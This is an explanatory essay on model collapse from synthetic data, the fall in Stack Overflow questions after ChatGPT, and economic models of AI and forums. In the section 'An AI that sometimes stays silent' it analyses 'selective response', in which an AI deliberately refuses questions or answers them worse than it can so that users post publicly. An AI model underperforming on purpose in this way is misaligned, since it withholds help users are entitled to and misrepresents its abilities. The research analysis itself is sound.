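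### Choosing what to learn from

A developer can also change what a model learns from synthetic text. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, noticed that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it wrote itself than to new text. Their training rule ignores any token that the model already predicts with a probability above some threshold, such as 90%. The model therefore learns mainly from words it predicts less confidently, which are more likely to include rare ones. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reported that this method lets models tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic text.

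The researchers tested the rule on small Llama and Gemma models in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added one batch of new human text, so the share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. The 2.3 figure is how much synthetic data the models could take before their performance dropped below a set level. The rule delayed the decline, but the decline could still happen.

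The threshold also has to be set carefully, because in a bell-curve simulation a threshold of 0.85 slowed the narrowing, but at 0.80 the curve could widen without limit. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) found a similar side effect with a related method, the focal loss, which left a self-trained model underconfident in its predictions. A single temperature adjustment largely corrected this.

Even with ordinary training, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages. Their set-up was harsh because it replaced all the old text with a machine's paraphrase at each stage, which a developer would be unlikely to do. Collapse should therefore be slower where the old text is kept.

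Another remedy is to check synthetic data before training on it. This works best where a computer can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Suppose a model attempts 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The developer keeps only the correct solutions, 45 easy and 5 hard. Only half of the original attempts were correct, so the next model learns from better work than its predecessor usually produced.

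But hard problems now make up a tenth of the examples, down from half. If the developer repeats this without correcting the balance, the models may become very reliable at easy problems while training on fewer and fewer hard ones. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* cites a proof that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse and a 2026 study showing that biased selection can speed it up. A developer could restore the balance by making more attempts at the hard problems, though this would take more computing.

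### How much of the web do machines write?

More than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship, according to an August 2026 Pew Research Center finding reported in The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026). A chatbot may have written the whole page, or a person may have used one to polish a few paragraphs. Detectors also miss some AI writing and flag some human writing. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that most new training data could be machine-generated by 2030. They also cite an analysis that found synthetic images in LAION-5B, a large collection used to train image generators.

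The synthetic share of training data can be much lower than the one-third share among new pages. If nine tenths of a developer's collection predates ChatGPT and a third of the rest is synthetic, about 3% of the whole is synthetic. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the penalty depends on the square of the share, so a 3% share carries about a hundredth of the penalty of a one-third share. The share will rise as new pages accumulate, and faster if people write less. Models may get worse first on recent events, which no older text covers.

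Filtering can lower the share of machine-written text in training data, but imperfectly. Few companies use watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify machine-written text. A model's unusual confidence in its own text is also of limited use for detecting it. In Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues' test, the model that wrote the text showed this extra confidence, but the version from before its additional training did not. One company's model may therefore fail to recognise another's writing. Developers don't need to identify every author, though, if they can remove pages that are repetitive or wrong.

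### Have newer models got worse?

Leading AI models have kept improving while training on large amounts of synthetic data, contrary to predictions that machine-written text would soon ruin them. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that the most alarming results depended on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting old data. They wrote that leading developers were instead increasing computing power, improving data quality and adding to their collections of real and synthetic text. Meta, for example, trained its first generation of Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion.

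Much of this synthetic data also differs greatly from the output in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. Developers generate it for a purpose and can check it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes how they often train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The student can improve a lot this way, because the teacher's output contains information the student hasn't learned.

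The improvement in newer models doesn't show that machine-written web pages are harmless. Those models also had more computing power and better training methods, and they might have improved more with cleaner text. To measure any damage, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect pages and one with the same amount of human writing.

Average scores are also a poor test for the loss of rare cases, because they can improve while answers to rare questions get worse. In the same way, the voice assistant's average error fell while it became almost useless to non-native speakers. Schaeffer and colleagues, who reject the catastrophic predictions, take this danger seriously and say that a loss of diversity is already happening. That loss could hurt minorities most, since text by and about them is rarer. The people who post machine-written pages suffer almost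 none of that harm, which is why game theorists have taken an interest in model collapse.

Training on users' ratings can also make a model's answers less varied, as with the chatbot whose usual reply became flattery, so a loss of variety doesn't necessarily come from synthetic web text. A developer could separate the two causes by measuring the variety of the model's output before and after training on ratings.

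### Narrowing ideas in conversation

Variety can also shrink through the people who use a model. They may adopt an idea from a chatbot and repeat it in their own words. The next model then learns the idea from human-written text, which a filter for machine-written pages would not catch.

Suppose 60% of people hold one of two views. A model learns this split but, as in the temperature example, expresses the majority view 79% of the time. If one person in ten then adopts whatever view the model gave them, the majority grows to 62%, even though nobody has found new evidence for its view. A model that learned from the new split would express the majority view about 84% of the time, so the majority would grow again.

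In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them, and then absorb the reinforced beliefs in the next round of training, which could entrench false ones. They simulated this loop with language models acting as users, and looked for signs of it in logs of real conversations with GPT models. In the logs, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new versions, and the drops lasted.

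The timing fits the hypothesis, since a new version could pass on what it learned from earlier conversations. But a release changes many things at once. The developer may have altered the model's style for unrelated reasons, and a better model may attract different users or lead existing users to bring different tasks. If many people start using a chatbot for programming, their conversations will cover fewer ideas even if nobody's beliefs have changed. The logs also don't show what the new version learned from earlier conversations, so that part of the hypothesis remains unconfirmed.

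An experiment could test whether a model influences what its users write on their own. Researchers would randomly give similar people different versions of the model and later ask them to write about the same subjects without help. A narrower range of ideas in one group would show that its version had influenced the users. To show that this influence carries over to later models, researchers would also have to train successors on each group's writing and compare them.

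Some researchers call the continuous narrowing of ideas "knowledge collapse". *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) proposes using a variety of models instead of one. This makes sense if the models differ in what they leave out, because a dialect word that one has lost may survive in another. It would help much less if they had all trained on the same web pages and each other's answers.

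## What happens when people stop writing what the system learns from?

Much of chatbots' programming ability comes from training on public question-and-answer forums. The best known is Stack Overflow, where programmers post questions, volunteers answer them, and readers vote on both. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead often gets help faster, but the exchange adds nothing to the public record that later models could learn from.

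### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

In the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, weekly posts on Stack Overflow, including both questions and answers, fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. They had already been falling by about 7,000 a year. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, for countries where ChatGPT was not officially available. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was still bad at.

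Stack Overflow's posts fell by an average of 15% relative to these sites over the six months, and were down about 25% by the end. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, though the evidence for this was weaker. Burtch and colleagues used a different method and found a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard their 25% as a minimum because some people on the comparison sites were using ChatGPT too. That is reasonable, though the comparison can't rule out another cause that affected only the English-language site that winter.

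ChatGPT seems to have replaced more than bad or repetitive questions, whose loss would matter less. The share of posts with negative scores hardly changed. Posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%, those by people with more than 100 by 15%, and those by first-time users by only 8%. The more experienced groups mainly cut back on answers, perhaps because a smaller audience offers less recognition. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors also found that high-reputation users were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

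Votes are only a rough measure of what a model could learn from a post, since a clear question about a common problem may get many of them. Sharma and Li measured novelty instead by counting questions whose topic labels had never appeared together before. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, these rose by 3.9% after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell most for widely used programming languages, for which models already had the most examples. The early losses therefore probably included a lot of material that was not needed for training, as well as some that was.

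### Fewer than 1,000 questions a month

The decline since then has been far larger than anything in the original study. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
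| September 2026 | 969 |

The figures for recent months are unstable. For June 2026, Cornelißen's query gives 1,705 questions, while an earlier query in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave 1,076. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and questions from older months have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall trend.

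ChatGPT can't be the only cause, because the number of questions had almost halved before it existed. Many users blame the site's moderators, who were quick to close questions as duplicates and could be harsh with beginners. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users ran into a problem such as being closed, getting no response or receiving a negative score without explanation. An archive of about 24 million questions also leaves fewer new ones to ask. But if the decline from 2014 to 2022 had continued at the same percentage rate, there would still have been about 82,000 questions in September 2026. These earlier causes explain only a small part of the later collapse.

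AI tools are the obvious explanation for most of the rest. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers in its survey who used them rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Part of the fall may also be self-reinforcing, since people have less reason to ask questions on a forum where fewer people answer.

Wikipedia has lost readers on a much smaller scale. Its human page views from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025). Bots produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, the Pew Research Center reports, and some imitate people, so the human figure depends on how well Wikipedia detects them. Fewer views do not necessarily mean fewer edits, but 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*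 reports the Wikimedia Foundation's concern that a site with fewer visitors will recruit fewer volunteers and donors.

### Have the missing posts made any model worse?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues predict that the lack of new posts will harm future models, but they counted posts and did not test models. Leading models became much better at programming while posting on Stack Overflow declined. As with machine-written web pages, this progress doesn't rule out harm.

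Any harm should appear first in answers to questions about new software, which the old archive doesn't cover. Nobody can measure how much the missing posts would have helped a model, since they were never written. A developer could instead remove all the posts about an older programming library from the training data, keep its code and manual, and measure how much worse a model becomes at using the library. Cornelißen regards it as an open question whether models can make up for missing discussions with documentation and code alone.

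AI companies have several possible substitutes, including their usage logs. These contain the questions that people used to post publicly, and sometimes evidence of whether the answer worked, such as which edits Cursor's users keep or reject. But if the assistant fails and the programmer finds the solution alone, the log may never include that solution. The logs also belong to whoever runs the assistant, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expect the logs to give today's leading companies an advantage over new competitors.

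Companies can also pay for human writing. Stack Overflow sells licences to its data and became a partner of OpenAI in 2024, but a licence to an archive doesn't produce new questions. Companies can pay experts to write new answers, but they have to know what to ask, whereas people on a forum ask about problems they have run into, including ones nobody foresaw.

Stack Overflow says that reports of its death are exaggerated, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company acknowledges that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, but says that developers also report asking harder ones and checking AI answers on the site. A model could learn more from these harder questions than from the ones they replaced, but fewer than 1,000 questions a month can cover only a little of what programmers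 need to know.

### A model of the AI and the forum

Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, ask whether people could end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. In their model, users choose in each round between an AI that gets out of date and a forum that becomes less useful as people leave. The company that owns the AI chooses when to retrain it. In their main example, the values to a user are:

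AI's value = 3 × 0.5ᵗ

forum's value = 1 − p

Here t is the number of rounds since the last training, and p is the share of users who choose the AI. A freshly trained AI is worth 3 and loses half its value every round. The forum is worth 1 if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does. Users respond to what each option was worth in the previous round:

share choosing the AI = e^(β × AI's value) / (e^(β × AI's value) + e^(β × forum's value))

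The number β measures how strongly users respond to differences in value. They choose at random when β is 0, and they all take the better option when β is infinite. In the example, β is 1 and everyone starts with the AI. The next table shows what happens if the company trains the AI once and never again.

| Round | AI's value | Share using the AI | Forum's value | Average value to users | Total so far | Total with only the forum |
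|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 100% | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 64% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 42% | 0.58 | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 34% | 0.66 | 0.43 | 12.17 | 20 |

From round 3 on, users are worse off each round than they would be with the forum alone, but their early gains keep their total benefit higher until round 6. By round 20, a third of users still choose the AI even though it is worth almost nothing, because they respond only weakly to differences in value.

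The company would not choose this schedule, however. It earns 1 in a round when everyone uses the AI, and pays 0.6 a round to run it and 0.504 for each training. The results over 20 rounds are:

| Training rounds | Total value to users | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 12.2 | −3.3 |
| 1, 4, 7, 9, 12, 14 and 17 (most profitable) | 29.6 | 0.9 |
| Every round | 57.2 | −3.0 |
| No AI, only the forum | 20 | None |

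The most profitable retraining schedule leaves users better off than they would be with the forum alone, and their total benefit stays higher throughout. The company retrains because its users would otherwise drift back to the forum.

### When neglect is profitable

The result reverses if users always take the better option, which Taitler and Ben-Porat model by making β infinite and keeping the same values for the AI and the forum. Everyone starts with the AI, so the forum is empty and worth nothing. The AI's value keeps halving but never reaches zero, so nobody has a reason to leave. Retraining would win the company no extra users, so the company never retrains, however cheap that is. At the original prices, it makes a profit of 7.5 over the 20 rounds, while users get a total of 6 instead of the 20 the forum would have given them.

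Users who respond more sharply to quality (a higher β) end up with a worse AI. When β is 1, some people go back to a mediocre forum and keep it active, so the company has to compete with it. When β is infinite, nobody goes back to such a forum unless others do too.

The harmful outcome can occur even when users are not perfectly responsive. In the example Taitler and Ben-Porat use for their proof, β is 1, the AI's value is 3 × 0.5ᵗ + 0.5, and the forum's value is 0.51 − p. If the company never retrains, about 66% of users stay with the AI, and the rest use a forum whose value has fallen below zero. The average value settles at 0.28, compared with 0.51 if everyone used the forum, and after about 28 rounds users' total value is lower than it would have been with the forum alone. The proof makes training so expensive that the company loses money even if it trains only once, but the harmful outcome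 doesn't depend on this. One extra training brings in at most about 1.03 in revenue from additional users, so if training costs more than that, the company does best not to retrain, and it can still make a profit overall.

How well users fare depends largely on what a deserted forum is still worth to them. If an empty forum is still worth 0.2 because of its old answers, and users always take the better option, they leave the AI once its value falls below that. The company then does best to retrain about every four rounds, which gives users an average of 1.4 per round, more than the full forum's 1. Stack Overflow's archive is still online and may protect users in this way for now, though less as its answers go out of date.

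### Braess's paradox

Taitler and Ben-Porat named their result after a paradox about traffic that the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End by one of two routes:

- **Through A:** a narrow road to A takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, divided by 100. A wide road from A to End always takes 45 minutes.
- **Through B:** a wide road to B always takes 45 minutes. A narrow road from B to End takes the number of drivers divided by 100.

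The drivers split evenly, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. The narrow road to A never takes more than 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than the 45-minute wide road to B. For the same reason, every driver who reaches A takes the link and the other narrow road. Everyone now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and anyone who returned to an old route would take 85.

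The AI resembles the link in that people are right to use it, given what everyone else does, yet they would all be better off if it did not exist. But the link does its damage immediately and without anyone managing it, while the AI helps users at first and harms them only if its owner neglects it. The forum also gets worse as people leave, unlike roads, which get worse as more people use them.

The most practical difference is that an agreement to go back would last among the AI's users but not among the drivers. If all the drivers promised to ignore the link, the first to break the promise would get home in 40 minutes instead of 65, so the agreement would soon collapse. But if all the users of an outdated AI returned to the forum together, the forum would be worth 1 again and none of them would want to leave. They are stuck in the worse of two equilibria, and escaping takes coordination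 rather than lasting self-restraint. The company could win them back by retraining the AI, but that would benefit them too. In the model, the forum recovers as soon as its users return. A real forum might not recover if its experts have found other things to do.

### The price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how much a group loses when its members choose selfishly. It is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. For something people want to minimize, such as travel time, it is the worst equilibrium value divided by the best achievable one. In the road example, the best plan would send 500 drivers over the link and split the rest evenly between the old routes, for an average of 64.7 minutes. The equilibrium average is 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

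Taitler and Ben-Porat apply the idea to the company's choice of schedule:

price of anarchy = users' welfare under the best schedule for them / their welfare under the most profitable schedule

If several schedules are equally profitable, the price is calculated from the one that is worst for users. In the main example, with β = 1, the price is 57.2/29.6, or about 1.9. Users are still better off than they would be with only the forum, so a price above 1 does not mean that the AI is harmful.

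With an infinite β, users never leave, however worthless the AI becomes, so the price has no upper limit. Retraining every round would give users 3 per round, or 3T over T rounds. Without retraining, the total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which never exceeds 6. The price is the ratio of these totals, about T/2, which is 10 after 20 rounds and 100 after 200. In reality, users would probably switch to another company's AI as this one got worse, but the model has only one AI.

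### What a regulator could require

A regulator could limit how long a company may go without retraining its AI. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that the regulator knows how users value the AI and the forum and learns when each training happens, but doesn't know what share of people use the AI. The regulator can calculate how that share would change after a training if nobody had been using the AI at that point, and if everyone had. The true share lies between these two results, so the regulator can combine them to calculate a minimum and a maximum for users' welfare until the next training.

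Under the theorem, the schedule is beneficial if the minimum for the longest permitted gap is at least what the forum alone would provide, and harmful if the maximum is lower than that.

The condition that guarantees a benefit can be far too strict. In the main example, no retraining schedule passes, not even retraining every round, which is best for users. The calculation assumes the fewest possible AI users and the fewest possible forum users at the same time, which would leave some people using neither. It therefore puts the least users can get in a training round at 0, although they would get at least 1 however they split between the AI and the forum.

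A survey of users would help a lot. Suppose the company retrains every three rounds and surveys show that 62% to 66% of people use the AI at each training. The same method then guarantees users at least 4.0 over the three rounds, compared with 3 from the forum. But small survey errors can matter when users respond strongly. In another example from the paper, the AI eventually loses everyone if it starts with 70% of users and wins everyone if it starts with 80%.

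The test for harm has a different weakness, because it depends only on the longest gap. In the main example, a company that retrained every round for 80 rounds and then stopped for 20 would fail the test, even though its users would be much better off overall. The test is therefore reliable only when the gaps are about equally long.

### An AI that sometimes stays silent

The 2024 model leaves out the problem of missing training data. Retraining restores the AI's value to 3 even if the forum has been empty for years. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, put the forum's posts at the centre instead. Their follow-up concerns a new topic, such as a programming library that has just appeared, about which the AI knows nothing. Each question on the forum adds to its data, and each question that the AI answers does not:

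data next round = data now + share of users who ask the forum

The AI might therefore do better by refusing some questions at first, or by answering them less well than it could, so that people post them on the forum. Taitler and Ben-Porat call this selective response. Their example has 10 rounds, the forum is always worth 0.5, β is 10, and the AI's accuracy is 1 − e^(−0.3 × data). The table compares answering in every round with staying silent for four rounds.

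| Round | Always answers: accuracy | Always answers: share of users | Silent at first: accuracy | Silent at first: share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 44% | 35% | 45% | 0% |
| 5 | 59% | 71% | 70% | 88% |
| 10 | 70% | 88% | 74% | 92% |

Over the 10 rounds, silence raises the company's revenue by about 5% and users' welfare by about 8%. Nearly all the benefit to users comes after the fourth round, when the AI has learned from more posts. The revenue figure depends on the assumption that revenue grows with the square of the AI's share of users, which gives more weight to a large audience later than to a small one early.

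Silence doesn't always benefit both sides, and Taitler and Ben-Porat show that it can raise revenue while lowering welfare. The reason is that a bad AI can do more harm as it improves. In the example, the average value to users falls from 0.497 in the first round to 0.478 in the third if the AI always answers, because its rising accuracy attracts people who would still have done better on the forum. Improvement starts to help only above a threshold:

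threshold ≈ forum's value − 1.28/β

The threshold here is about 0.37. If the AI's value to users is below it, and the company promises to stay silent until it can do better, refusing to answer in the current round can't reduce users' total welfare. A regulator applying this rule would have to estimate the quality of both the AI and the forum for every new topic.

The model also assumes that everyone whose question the AI doesn't answer posts on the forum, and that the forum stays equally good however few people use it. These assumptions were more plausible when Stack Overflow received 100,000 questions a month. Today, someone with an unanswered question about a new library might find few volunteers there or give up.

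Taitler and Ben-Porat acknowledge that competition is a further obstacle. If one company's AI refuses to answer, its users can turn to another company's AI instead of the forum. The first company would lose customers, and its rivals could also train on any resulting forum posts, because those are public. So no company would want to be the one that sends its users to the forum, even if every company might benefit from a more active one.

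## Can everyone lose when each person gains from using AI?

In Taitler and Ben-Porat's forum model, users can end up worse off because they leave a forum and the AI's owner then lets the AI go out of date. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, reach a similar result in a model without a forum or a company. People work in pairs, and the AI gets worse as more of them use it because its output becomes its training data.

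### The collaboration game

Two people produce something together, such as a report, and share its value equally. Each has three options:

- **Work.** This costs c_h in effort and adds b to the value of the product.
- **Use AI.** This costs c_a, which is less than c_h, and adds a.
- **Do nothing.** This costs nothing and adds nothing.

The value of an AI contribution falls as AI use spreads:

a = b − m × share of people using AI

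The number m measures how severe model collapse is. Each person then receives

payoff = half of own contribution + half of partner's contribution − own cost

The partner's half is the same whatever the person does, so only the rest of the formula affects the choice. Working gives b/2 − c_h, using AI gives a/2 − c_a, and doing nothing gives 0.

People in the model don't work this out. They meet partners at random in a very large population and tend to copy whatever pays better than average:

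growth rate of a strategy = its average payoff − everyone's average payoff

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to study how successful traits spread.

In the main example, b = 4.5, c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5 and m = 2. Before the AI is available, everyone works, because half of a person's own contribution (2.25) is worth more than the effort (2). Each person earns 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The table shows what happens as AI use spreads.

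| Share using AI | Value of an AI contribution | Worker's payoff | AI user's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 (for the first user) | 2.50 |
| 12.5% | 4.25 | 2.48 | 2.86 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 4.00 | 2.44 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| 50% | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 1.94 | 1.69 | 1.75 |

The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort and gives up almost nothing, so others follow. Copying stops when half the population uses AI, because both groups then earn 2.25. If use went higher, workers would earn more than AI users, and some people would go back to working. Everyone now earns 10% less than when nobody used AI, including those who have never used it.

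An agreement to give up the AI would not last, because if everybody went back to work and earned 2.5 again, the first person to break the agreement would earn 3. In this respect, this AI is more like the new link in Braess's paradox than the neglected AI in the forum model is.

### Four kinds of task

Baumann and colleagues sort tasks by two features. A task has a high incentive if people would do it without AI, which requires b > 2c_h. Collapse is strong if it can make AI so much worse that some people prefer to work without it, which requires m > 2(c_h − c_a). The next table has one example of each combination, all with c_h = 2 and c_a = 1.5.

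| Task | b | m | Without AI | With AI | Change in average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High incentive, strong collapse | 4.5 | 2 | Everyone works | Half work, half use AI | −0.25 |
| High incentive, weak collapse | 4.5 | 0.4 | Everyone works | Everyone uses AI | +0.10 |
| Low incentive, strong collapse | 3.5 | 2 | Nobody works | A quarter use AI, the rest do nothing | +0.38 |
| Low incentive, weak collapse | 3.5 | 0.4 | Nobody works | Everyone uses AI | +1.60 |

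The large gain in the last row comes mostly from overcoming free-riding. Without AI, each partner would earn 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 if both worked. But a worker gets back only 1.75 from a contribution that costs 2, so neither works. AI lowers the cost to 1.5, and half of an AI contribution is worth 1.55 even when everyone uses AI. Each person therefore gains 0.05 from their own contribution and also receives half of their partner's.

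But weak collapse can be harmful. With b = 4.5 and m = 0.8, everyone would use AI and earn 3.7 − 1.5 = 2.2, less than the original 2.5. A population that switches entirely from work to AI loses if m is greater than c_h − c_a, which is 0.5 here. So the absence of human workers doesn't show that the AI is better than they were.

### Why the mixture lowers welfare

The paper's main theorem concerns tasks that people would do anyway. If the AI leads to a stable mixture of workers and AI users, average welfare is always lower than it was without AI. Quality doesn't have to fall in a straight line for this to hold. The proof needs only a few steps:

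1. Without AI, every worker has a partner who also works, so each earns b − c_h.
2. In a stable mixture, workers and AI users earn the same, since otherwise people would go on copying the more successful group.
3. AI costs less than working, so the two can earn the same only if an AI contribution is worth less than a human one.
4. A worker puts in the same effort as before, but some partners now contribute less. Workers therefore earn less than they did.
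5. AI users earn the same as workers, so they also earn less than they did.

The size of the loss has a simple formula:

loss in average welfare = share using AI × (c_h − c_a)

In the main example, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each AI user saves 0.5 in effort but contributes 1 less to the product. The user bears only half of that shortfall, which equals the effort saved, and the partner bears the other half.

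The theorem depends on this sharing as much as on model collapse. If people in the example worked alone and kept the whole product, AI use would spread only until an AI contribution was 0.5 below a human one. That happens at 25% use, where everyone earns 2.5, the same as without AI. Falling quality would cancel the benefit of AI but leave no one worse off. The model fits a team writing software together better than it fits someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday.

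### The best amount of AI use

If x is the share of people using AI, average welfare in a task that nobody leaves undone is

average welfare = b − c_h + (c_h − c_a)x − mx²

In the main example, the average is 2.5 + 0.5x − 2x², which peaks at 2.53 when x is 12.5%. People as a group do better than they would without AI until its share reaches 25%, and worse beyond that. So the harm comes from overuse, and a ban would give up a small benefit. Whenever the outcome is a stable mixture of workers and AI users, the share using AI is four times the best share and twice the share at which the gain disappears.

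People overuse AI because they ignore two losses it causes others. At 12.5% AI use, one more person who switches from work to AI saves 0.5 in effort. Their contribution is worth 0.25 less than human work, so they and their partner each lose 0.125. The switch also makes the AI slightly worse for its existing users, who together lose 0.25. The total loss of 0.5 cancels the saving, but the person notices only their own loss of 0.125 and sees a gain of 0.375.

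A tax of 0.375 on each use would hold AI use at 12.5%. If the government returned the revenue equally, everyone would earn 2.53. Without that payment, workers would earn 2.48, slightly less than before the AI existed, even though the average had risen. The possible gain over a world without AI is only about 1%, so in this example a limit is valuable mainly because it prevents a 10% loss.

### When one habit covers two tasks

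People who get used to using AI for one kind of work may also use it for another. Baumann and colleagues study this with a population that divides its time between "busy-work", which people would skip without AI, and "poetry", which they would do anyway. In their example, b = 3, m = 1.5 and c_a = 0.7 for both tasks, and the effort of working is 1.8 for busy-work and 1 for poetry. The table compares people who choose separately for each task with people whose habits make them treat both alike.

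| Time spent on busy-work | Change in welfare, separate choices | Change in welfare, one habit | Share using AI, one habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.12 | −0.12 | 40% |
| 25% | +0.11 | −0.33 | 67% |
| 50% | +0.34 | −0.65 | 93% |
| 56% | +0.40 | −0.75 | 100% |
| 75% | +0.57 | +0.80 | 100% |

When people choose separately whether to use AI for busy-work and for poetry, more busy-work always makes the AI more valuable. But if using AI is a single habit that covers both, more busy-work makes things worse at first, because it gives people a stronger reason to adopt AI and they then use it for poetry too. Testing the AI only on busy-work would miss this damage.

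The sudden change between the last two rows occurs because habits carry over from one task to another. Once busy-work takes up more than 62.5% of people's time, the habit of idleness carries over, and without AI they would do nothing at all, not even poetry. Below that level, the habit of working carries over, so people without AI do busy-work they would normally skip, which makes their welfare unusually high. When time is evenly divided, welfare without AI is 1.6 with a single habit but only 1.0 with separate choices. With AI and a single habit, it is 0.95. Most of the loss of 0.65 therefore comes from losing a helpful habit of working, which real people may not have.

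The effect can occur even when habits aren't completely rigid. Baumann and colleagues also let people switch approaches between tasks for a penalty. Even with a penalty of 0.02, adding busy-work reduced the welfare effect when there was little busy-work to begin with. At 0.2, the results almost matched those for a single habit. For comparison, AI saves 0.3 in effort on poetry and 1.1 on busy-work. Nobody has measured this penalty for real users.

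### Does quality have to fall with use?

The theorem and some other economic models assume the decline in quality, so their agreement is not evidence that it happens. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) multiplies the AI's quality by two factors that can only reduce it. One represents model collapse and falls as AI use grows. The other falls as people rely more on AI relative to their own knowledge and so catch fewer of its errors. In *Generative AI Meets Data Quality* (Chang, Xie and Zhang, 2025), firms can replace real-world data with much cheaper AI-generated data, but they then make more errors.

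The experiments on model collapse offer only limited support, since the worst declines occurred when researchers discarded the original data, and leading models have kept improving. Baumann and colleagues reply that existing studies probably understate the risk, because small early effects can build up. They point to AI-written material in Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific papers, but its presence there doesn't show how much it harms a model. Their formula also omits the option developers have to keep an old model in service if the new one turns out worse. Lasting harm is therefore more likely to be missed improvements than a steady decline.

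User feedback can also make an AI better. Suppose that in the main example an AI contribution is worth 3.3 when hardly anyone uses AI and 4.3 when everyone does:

a = 3.3 + share of people using AI

The first user would save 0.5 in effort but lose 0.6, so nobody starts. If more than 20% began to use it, everyone else would follow and average welfare would rise from 2.5 to 2.8, so the danger here is too little use. At exactly 20%, workers and AI users earn the same and the average is only 2.4, but the theorem doesn't apply because this mixture is unstable. One more user makes the AI better and attracts others, and one fewer has the opposite effect.

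Everyone can still lose when use improves the AI. If its contribution rises only from 3.3 to 3.7, everyone will use it once more than half of people do, and each will earn 2.2. A user who then went back to work would earn 0.1 less. The improved AI is still worse than human work by more than the effort it saves, and the user's partner bears half of the difference. The theorem also holds when quality rises with early use and falls later, provided that it is falling when the population settles into a mixture.

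Progress in research does not guarantee a better outcome either. If research adds 0.5 to the value of every AI contribution in the main example, AI use rises from 50% to 75%. Each contribution is still worth 3.5, and average welfare drops from 2.25 to 2.13. An improvement of 1 leads everyone to use AI and lowers average welfare to 2. Only an improvement of more than 1.5 leaves people better off than they were without AI.

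### When AI output is good data

The data that come from using AI could be better or worse than the human data they replace. Cai's *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) derives this from a model in which firms try to predict changing conditions, such as demand for a product. A worker relies on current public information and personal observation. An AI also uses the whole record of the past, which helps it predict well, but its decisions then mostly repeat what the record already contains. AI use lowers the quality of future data if

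AI's new information / worker's new information < 1 + (past data / current public information)

Each term measures how precisely that source reveals current conditions. If past data are twice as informative as current public information, the AI's own observations must be more than three times as informative as a worker's for its use to improve the data. Better past data raise this threshold because the AI then relies on them more. Go can meet this condition because a program learns about good moves by playing against itself.

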